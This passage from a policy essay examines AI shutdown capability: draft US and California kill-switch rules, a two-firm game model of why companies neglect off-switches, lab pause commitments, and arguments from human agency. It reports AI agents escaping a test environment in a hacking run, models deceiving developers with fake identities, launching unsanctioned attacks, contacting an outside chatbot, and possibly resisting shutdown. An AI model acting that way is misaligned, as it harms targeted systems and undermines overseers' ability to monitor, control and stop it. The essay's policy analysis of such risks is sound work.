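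A government lawyer could contest both points. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had escaped from theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. Although the model was unreleased, OpenAI might still qualify as a covered entity because of the products it sells. The bill would then require the company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which a court might read as including internal models. Legislators could remove much of the doubt by exempting an incident only if its effects stay inside the test environment.

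Even a better-drafted bill couldn't have ended the attack while it was happening, because DHS wouldn't have known whom to order to shut down the agents until OpenAI recognised them as its own.

The reporting deadline might have made more difference after the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, if that qualified as a covered incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the Australian agency, almost twice as long as the draft bill would allow. But OpenAI's report would have gone to DHS, which the bill doesn't require to warn victims. The bill also exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information requests.

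In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again, though his party will then control the House. If the bill became law at the very end of the session, the rules requiring companies to be able to shut a system down would be due around April 2027. DHS's voluntary standards on how to do so would not be due until about July.

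### Rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers oversight of AI developers. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but she hadn't published its text by the end of the month. Lieu accepts that federal rules can displace state ones but doesn't accept that they should stop states from going further.

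*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block releases could have prevented the June dispute from becoming a recall, because the government would have had to make its case before customers depended on the model. The power wouldn't have helped in July, because OpenAI hadn't released the model it was running.

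### California's second attempt

California came close to requiring off-switches in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with very large amounts of computing, at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control, so developers wouldn't have had to recall weights they had already released. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions in which they would carry out a shutdown. Companies that run large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models.

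Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, although DHS could revise its thresholds every year.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom returned to the idea. On 18 September he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which told a state agency to advise him by mid-November on possible changes to the law but didn't give anyone the power to shut down a model. One possible change was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. This proposal is closer to the regular testing that refineries do than anything in the other American texts. But California is still setting up the system for approving these organisations,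 and the order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design more powerful versions of themselves. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian, so a shutdown order from the state could affect users everywhere, as the Commerce Department's did.

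The legislature would still have to pass these proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but doesn't require an off-switch.

### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. This criticism is fairer for some kill-switch measures than for others.

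| Measure | Who decides | What stops | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to a model | On national security grounds, with no published test | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | One high-risk system | When they judge it necessary | Adopted, but legislators have moved to delay it |
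| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | When "necessary and appropriate" | In force |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from one account to the whole system | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | The state | A company's model | In an emergency | Proposal |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Training, and every copy it controls | In conditions it set out beforehand | Vetoed in 2024 |

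H.R. 9917 gives the fullest answer of the American proposals still under discussion. It names the person who decides, but it defines loss of control so loosely that much of when to order a shutdown is left to that person's judgment. The draft never defines "shut down", so it is unclear whether an order would cover older versions, copies the company runs for itself, or models customers have trained further. SB 1047 handled this better by including derivatives and tying the duty to whatever the developer controlled.

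The draft also sets no expiry date for a shutdown and no test that a company must pass before restarting its system. In June, Anthropic and the government had to negotiate the end of a shutdown themselves while customers waited. If each order expired unless officials decided to renew it, companies would have some protection against an official who preferred not to decide, but a dangerous system could come back because a deadline had passed.

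Colgan and colleagues complain instead that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 addresses this more than most proposals do, because it would require working switches and outside verification. But its orders would bind only the company that qualifies under the bill, not a network operator, a landlord or someone running a stolen copy. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a firm loses control of an agent that runs a licensed model on rented machines. That firm would probably earn too little for the bill to apply. The model's developer might earn enough, but it has no switch that reaches those machines.

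## What commercial pressure does to shutdown capability

No American law yet requires AI developers to keep an off-switch, so each company decides how much to spend on one. That spending is easy to postpone because an off-switch attracts few customers and may go unused for years, while a competitor can spend the same amount on a better model.

Commercial pressure can weaken shutdown capability in four ways. A company may never build it, build it but not test it, test it but not use it when it is needed, or use it but soon reverse the shutdown. In each case, the company is trying to avoid a different cost.

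### Where the pressure acts

Companies that never build the capability mostly want to avoid slower releases. Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the research runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools, and the July hacking test was among the runs it did not monitor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tougher security. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson said OpenAI would not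 pass this cost directly to customers, so it probably reduces the company's margins.

By November OpenAI also had a central switch for its research models, called the Control Room. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Within 35 seconds of an order, the switch cuts off a model's output at the inference service, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. If the Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. These are good design choices, and OpenAI could have made them before any breach.

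Testing a shutdown switch on a live service costs revenue. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or roughly $1 million every ten minutes. A monthly ten-minute drill across the whole service would interrupt about $11 million in revenue a year. The true loss would be smaller, because subscribers pay by the month and many customers would come back after the drill. Still, a manager who replaced monthly drills with a yearly one would avoid about $10 million of interruptions a year, and that saving would appear in the quarterly accounts. According to the test-interval formula for safety systems, the change would also make the switch about twelve times as likely to fail when needed, a risk the accounts would not include.

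A company that has tested its shutdown switch may still hesitate to use it for fear of losing customers. If it shuts the system down, customers move to a competitor the same day, and some won't return. This loss is nearly certain, while the harm the shutdown would prevent is usually uncertain and may fall on someone else.

Once a system is off, customers who cannot work without it lose more each day, and they press its operator to turn it back on. The people the shutdown protects often don't know they were in danger, so they don't push to keep it off.

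### Two firms and an off-switch

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a firm can abandon a capability that it would keep if its rivals had to keep it too. Two firms each decide whether to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Maintaining it costs a firm 1. If only one firm does so, it also loses 4 in sales to its rival, which releases products faster and never interrupts service. A firm without the capability has a 2% chance of a disaster that costs the firm 100 and other people 900. In this first version of the model, the capability always prevents the disaster.

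A firm that would be alone in keeping the capability compares an expected disaster loss of 0.02 × 100, or 2, with a cost of 1 plus 4 in lost sales, or 5, so it drops the capability. Under a rule that binds both firms, neither loses sales, so each compares 2 with 1 and keeps it. For society, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, and the cost is only 1, because the 4 in sales moves from one firm to the other.

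The table shows how each combination of choices changes the first firm's expected profit.

| | Rival keeps the capability | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the capability | −1 | −5 |
| Firm drops it | +2 | −2 |

The firm is better off by 3 if it drops the capability, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both firms drop it and end up at −2 when they could both have been at −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone.

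In the model, a firm may also have reason to keep a switch but neglect it. Suppose the switch prevents only 77% of disasters, and regular drills costing 0.5 would raise this to 95%. The firm skips the drills because the improvement is worth only 0.18 × 2, or 0.36, to it, even though it is worth 0.18 × 20, or 3.6, to society. A law that only required firms to have a switch would therefore leave the switch poorly tested.

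### What could change the calculation

Liability would make the firm pay for more of the harm. Without a rule, the firm will keep the capability only if it expects to lose more than 5 by dropping it, which means a disaster has to cost it more than 250. Courts would have to make it pay more than 150 of the 900 that falls on others, or about a sixth. Liability may still fall short of this, because a company can't pay out more than it has and some victims won't be able to prove who caused their losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation in addition to liability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises the industry, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that liability is vital but isn't enough alone.

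Reputation might reduce the lost sales. If safety-minded customers brought back more than 3 of the 4, the firm would keep the capability unprompted. Amodei makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls the effect a "Race to the Top" and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But most of his evidence concerns recruits, and he says only that a similar effect sometimes appears with customers. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice partly to show that they would fit in. Outsiders also can't see whether an off-switch works, so a company can earn the same reputation with one it never tests.

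Rivals abroad limit what a national rule can achieve. If competitors outside the rule would still take at least 1 of the 4 in sales, keeping the capability would cost a firm bound by the rule at least 2, leaving it no better off than if it gave the capability up. The rule therefore has to cover the rivals responsible for more than three-quarters of the lost sales. That may be hard to achieve. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the American companies' appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

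A firm may also change its mind about the danger. If it came to believe the chance of disaster was above 5%, it would keep the capability, even alone. A frightening incident can have this effect, at least until people stop thinking about it.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team more likely to win, but the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. They found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. A team that didn't mind who won would have no reason to take less care. The two-firm model, by contrast, has no finishing line, so a firm that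 dropped its off-switch last year can build one this year if customers or the law give it a reason.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This finding is relevant to OpenAI's November 2026 proposal that companies agree on limits to how capable future systems may become. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has begun publishing how well successive models predict text, to help establish a common measure of progress. Companies need such a measure to enforce a shared limit. Without the limit, each company would learn from the same figures how far behind it was.

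### Fines and revenue

A government can try to offset commercial pressure with fines. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is about $137 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, about 15% of that.

The comparison makes defiance look more profitable than it would be, because it counts the revenue a company loses by shutting down a model but not the electricity and computing power it saves. If serving customers costs 60 cents of every dollar they pay, a day's shutdown would cost OpenAI about $55 million, still well above the fine. The fine would be larger than the loss only if the company kept less than about 15 cents of each dollar. An order might also cover only one of several models, and the company would lose very little by obeying if that model's customers moved to another OpenAI model.

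A company that defied the order could face more than fines. The government could ask a court to enforce it, and executives who ignored the court would risk serious personal penalties. Public agencies might cancel contracts. Victims of a disaster would have a strong case against a company that had defied an order meant to prevent it.

A fixed fine is a much heavier burden for smaller companies. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system, the minimum for the bill to apply, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so each daily fine of $20 million would cost it two weeks' revenue. The European Union instead caps its fine at a share of turnover. For OpenAI, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A company would pay that only once, while the American fines would exceed it after 75 days of defiance.

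### Customers who cannot do without it

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, since one could disrupt workflows around the world. An organisation can come to depend on a system without anyone deciding that it should. If a company replaces its overnight support staff with an agent and then has to shut the agent down, it can restart the agent in minutes but can't rehire the staff in a night. After a year or two, the people who remember how to do the work may have left.

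A customer with a backup contract for another company's AI can keep working through a shutdown, so it has less reason to demand a quick restart. That customer is also the easiest to lose. In the two-firm model, if customers were well prepared, stopping a system would do less harm, but the developer would lose more than 4 in sales. Backups therefore can't replace a rule that also binds the developer's rivals.

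Customer pressure led OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

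The GPT-4o episode shows how quickly customers can get a decision reversed, even when they have a newer model from the same company. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have restored a model it considered dangerous, because the company had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its product. OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw the model succeeded after most users had moved to newer models over six months. An emergency shutdown would not allow that much time. Customers also have less influence when someone other than the developer decides. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had to wait for the government to allow the two withdrawn models back.

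### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Persistence is attractive in a commercial agent, so OpenAI had to weigh it against the unauthorised behaviour.

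The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers. Jackson (2026), *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes users responding with promises to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but points out that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The decision was a real commercial sacrifice that a simple version of the two-firm model would not have predicted.

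It was also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a system that people were using. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Customers missed an improvement but lost nothing they already had, and nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1. OpenAI kept the underlying model to build on and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

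Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, would have been a harder test. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI did not withdraw it. The two models' results may not be comparable, and the company may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but one obvious difference is that GPT-6 Astra had customers.

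Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one making it, because the companies trailing it have even stronger incentives to release a risky model. In the two-firm model, a firm that holds back a product on its own gives its rival the payoff of 4.

### The Seoul promise

Companies have also promised in advance to stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below those limits. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, notes that the agreement had no legal force, left the limits undefined and didn't bind companies that hadn't signed.

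The companies promised restraint in building and releasing models but didn't agree on any mechanism for stopping one, so the headline's "kill switch" overstates the agreement. The promise shows that competitors can publicly accept the principle of a limit, but not that any of them would obey the limit when doing so was expensive.

Twelve companies then published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in other dangerous industries, partly because new laws increasingly refer to them. A regulator may later hold a company to the text of its framework, which gives the company a reason to keep the text vague.

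### How the pause commitments changed

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

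This claim is stronger than the lone firm's complaint about lost sales, because it implies that the public would lose too. The two-firm model offers a rough check. When one firm keeps its off-switch, society avoids an expected loss of 20 at a cost of 1. The sales that move to the careless rival would cancel that benefit only if they raised the rival's chance of disaster by about two percentage points, from 2% to almost 4%. That could happen if the careful firm's work was also making its rivals safer, or if the first company to reach some level of capability gained a lasting advantage. It is less plausible for a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's argument may therefore justify refusing an indefinite pause, but not lacking the ability to pause.

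Amodei's position changed again that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and says that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom". Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did, but Amodei left limits on the pace of development to agreements between companies and governments. In November he still considered pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas a threshold written in advance would let outsiders judge whether the time to stop had come.

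OpenAI kept its commitment long enough to act on it. Its first framework, from December 2023, allowed for limits on both developing and releasing models. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capabilities, and during development for any model that reached "Critical". It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and kept a more protective standard than the rival's.

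On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that fell short of its new security requirements. Eleven days later it announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and feedback, on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons, and notes that OpenAI had committed to do so in its framework.

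A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as 日本時事新聞 reports, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The long delay before the first stop shows that having a switch that works in 35 seconds doesn't make people decide to use it any sooner.

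These pauses are the best evidence against the idea that competition always wins. They delayed OpenAI during a close race, and one of them followed from a threshold it had set in advance. But they applied to research and training while products stayed on sale, and they ended within weeks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some of their work but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Just after the framework had constrained OpenAI for the first time, the company also said it would rewrite the document. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, since the breach of Hugging Face had exposed dangers that the old version didn't handle well, but OpenAI could also use it to loosen them.

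Google DeepMind had earlier made its commitment partly conditional on what its competitors did. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, it planned to put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it began to take shutdown resistance more seriously, adding the risk that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down.

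By early 2026, all three companies had published some version of the argument that a firm can't be expected to hold back when its rivals don't. This fits the two-firm model well, but it doesn't prove that competition caused each change, because the companies had also learned more about their AI models and about which of their old rules were practical.

### The option to buy time

Employees of these companies have described the pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026. The signatories expect progress to accelerate once AI systems can do much of the research needed to build their successors. The letter states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Freelance Informer's *Can AI disable its own kill switch?*).

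The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow the whole industry deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Freelance Informer introduces the statement as tech workers "calling for a pause", but the signatories did not ask anyone to pause now or mention switching off a system that is already running.

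The letter grew from 1,171 signatures to at least 1,293. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who would all have a say in any decision to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the industry feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, because "we can't do it alone" is also a convenient thing for a company to say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that such companies should regulate themselves.

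Before the July letter, *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed that developers all pause when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous ones. Competition law is one obstacle, since regulators usually object when rivals agree to hold back their products. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who signed the letter, said that antitrust rules are among the things that hamper coordination, and Amodei thinks that some useful agreements would need government support for legal reasons.

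Distrust is another obstacle. In the two-firm model, a firm that joins an agreement loses 1 if its rival keeps its word and 5 if the rival cheats. Without an agreement, both firms drop the capability and each expects to lose 2. So joining is worthwhile only if the firm puts the chance of cheating below 25%. Amodei proposes his embedded evaluators partly so that companies can verify each other's promises. To verify a promise about an off-switch, the evaluators would have to watch someone use it.

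## Shutdown as a matter of human agency

In the two-firm model, an off-switch is worth only as much as the disasters it prevents. Many people who want one also value it because they think it keeps humans in charge of what a machine does, and that without it humans lose that control even if the machine treats them well.

Suppose a city hands its traffic lights, buses and road repairs to an AI system that never makes a mistake, and everyone knows this. An off-switch would add no safety. On the agency view, the city should keep one anyway, because the streets belong to the residents, who might want to run them differently, even if the result is worse. No real system is this good, so in practice the safety and agency arguments usually both support having an off-switch. They differ on who should control it and what else people need besides it.

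### The Declaration and its poll

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states the agency view under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", where it says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Another principle calls for an off-switch on powerful systems, and a third opposes building systems that can resist shutdown. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the text in March 2026. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Signing commits them to fairly little, since the institute's version asks them to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles.

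The institute also sponsored an online poll of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 83% of voters agreed that powerful AI systems "must have mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them ...". According to the full results in *AI Principles* (2026), 69% agreed strongly, 14% agreed somewhat, 14% weren't sure and 3% disagreed.

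Another question asked voters to choose between two statements. In the first, people keep control of AI. They choose which tasks to hand over, know how the system is behaving and can halt it. Powerful AI has a dependable off-switch, and its builders are honest about its abilities. In the second, AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter, and mandatory oversight blocks useful systems. Voters preferred the first by 77% to 11%, with 12% unsure.

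These answers are good evidence that very few American voters object to off-switches in principle, but much weaker evidence of what voters would give up to have them. The shutdown question included no tradeoff, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. The paired question did include one, but a voter who cared only about honest builders would also have chosen the first statement. Neither question covered who should control the switch.

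Wording can change such results a good deal. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults in March, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment. When the same survey asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide alone to take a life, only 57% said no. Opinions may also be less settled than they look. In the same week as the institute's poll, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of US adults had heard or read a lot about AI and 48% only a little.

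Quinnipiac University (2026) comes closer to testing the agency view by asking who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Some 81% still wanted a person and an AI together, 14% wanted only a person and 3% wanted only the AI. Many of the 81% may have thought that a pair would catch more than either alone. The 14% apparently accepted less accurate readings to keep AI out, though they may not have believed that AI would be more accurate.

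### A user, an operator and a society

In the claim that people must be able to stop AI, "people" can mean users, operators, or society. A user has agency if they can refuse a tool, for instance by closing an app or asking for a human instead. An operator has agency if they have authority over the system they run. A society has agency if it can give up a use of AI that it has come to regret. The off-switch in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is for operators. Under its other principles, AI should not addict or enfeeble users, and AI development should not severely limit society's future options.

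A way to stop or refuse AI can help one of these groups without helping the others. An employer that screens job applications with AI can stop the system at any time, but an applicant can't refuse it without giving up the job. Someone who deletes a chatbot from their phone has refused it completely, though it keeps running for everyone else. A legislature that bans AI screening from next year exercises society's agency, but the ban doesn't help an engineer who is trying to stop a faulty AI agent tonight.

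Society could lose the power to reverse course even if every operator had a perfect off switch for its AI systems. If each firm would lose its customers by stopping alone, and no government could make them all stop together, the firms would keep their systems running.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to classify. The US government overrode both the operator and its users, which might suggest that society was exercising control, but officials acted through a private letter and did not consult the public. The withdrawal showed the power of the state, which is only sometimes the same as a society's power to decide.

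### Delegation that people can take back

The philosophical case for an off-switch starts with delegation. Someone who authorises an agent to sign contracts for them keeps their authority only as long as they can withdraw the permission. The same goes for a company that hands its purchasing to an AI agent. But the right to withdraw permission is of little use to someone who has no idea what the agent is doing in their name, so delegation also requires some understanding.

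Philosophers have developed this into a theory of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had explained it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control.

They call the first one "tracking". The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the facts that bear on those reasons, and its behaviour must change when the reasons or facts do. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent could fail in the same way if it stopped when its operator cancelled the task but carried on when the operator needed its computers for an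 emergency. It would be tracking the state of the task instead of the operator's reasons.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control.

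Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who was sober when they started drinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a pilot locked into an automated system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. He may still be to blame if he could have checked the system before taking off. They add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, a company that deploys an agent without finding out whether it can stop the agent can't later use its inability to do so as an excuse.

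An off-switch alone meets neither condition. A guard who presses a button whenever a light comes on can stop the machine but has no basis for judging whether he should. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that adding a person guarantees little when the system works far faster than people can follow. Control can also exist without anyone at a switch. A self-driving car that reliably obeys traffic law tracks the legislators' reasons, whatever its passenger would prefer. Nor does control make the result good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is guilty because he is in control of it.

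Pope Leo XIV (2026) also argued from responsibility in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI experts on 30 October. He said that because people make AI, they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, when necessary, refusing its applications. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human oversight. He opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaves people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity" (translation from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). His argument is close to the tracing condition, and it makes stopping a system a duty as well as a right, because people who could have refused the system are answerable for letting it run.

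The address isn't entirely independent of the Declaration. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting, though the Pope had already set out much of his position in an encyclical that May.

### Who holds the switch

Critics of powerful off-switches worry that they concentrate power, because anyone who can cut off a service that hospitals and newspapers rely on can also threaten to do it. People who want AI to be stoppable often share this worry. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration adopted at the Vatican in July, opposes fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to halt it, and warns that a few countries and corporations increasingly hold the most advanced AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll,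 69% preferred a statement against concentrating control of AI, and 16% preferred one that accepted it. Keeping AI stoppable can conflict with preventing the concentration of power, because the few countries and corporations that hold the most advanced AI would probably hold the off-switches too.

Going without a shutdown switch wouldn't distribute power more widely, though. A company that runs a model already decides who may use it and on what terms, so the ability to stop it adds little to the company's influence over customers. The objection applies more strongly to governments, which would gain a power they mostly lack. The Pope's answer, according to the Associated Press report, was to call for independent oversight so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

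Requiring more people to agree to a shutdown makes it harder to abuse but slower. One compromise would be to let a single official order a two-day pause and require a court's approval for anything longer. This would limit the damage a dishonest official could do, and an emergency pause wouldn't have to wait for a hearing.

### When people can't do without the system

People may be unable to use their right to stop a system if they can no longer manage without it. Customers who depend on one company's model face a small version of this problem, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one.

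Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments broadly serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because both need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, that need disappears, and people have less money and leverage to steer with. They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

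People could lose influence over AI systems as a whole even if each system does what its operator asks and stops when told. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind those that didn't. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. A vote to switch the systems off could be legal, but carrying it out could ruin the country.

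This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, or people pushed back while their work was still needed, the process might stop well short of disempowerment. But the worry about shutdown would remain, because a country could become unable to run its hospitals or tax offices without AI long before the full scenario came true.

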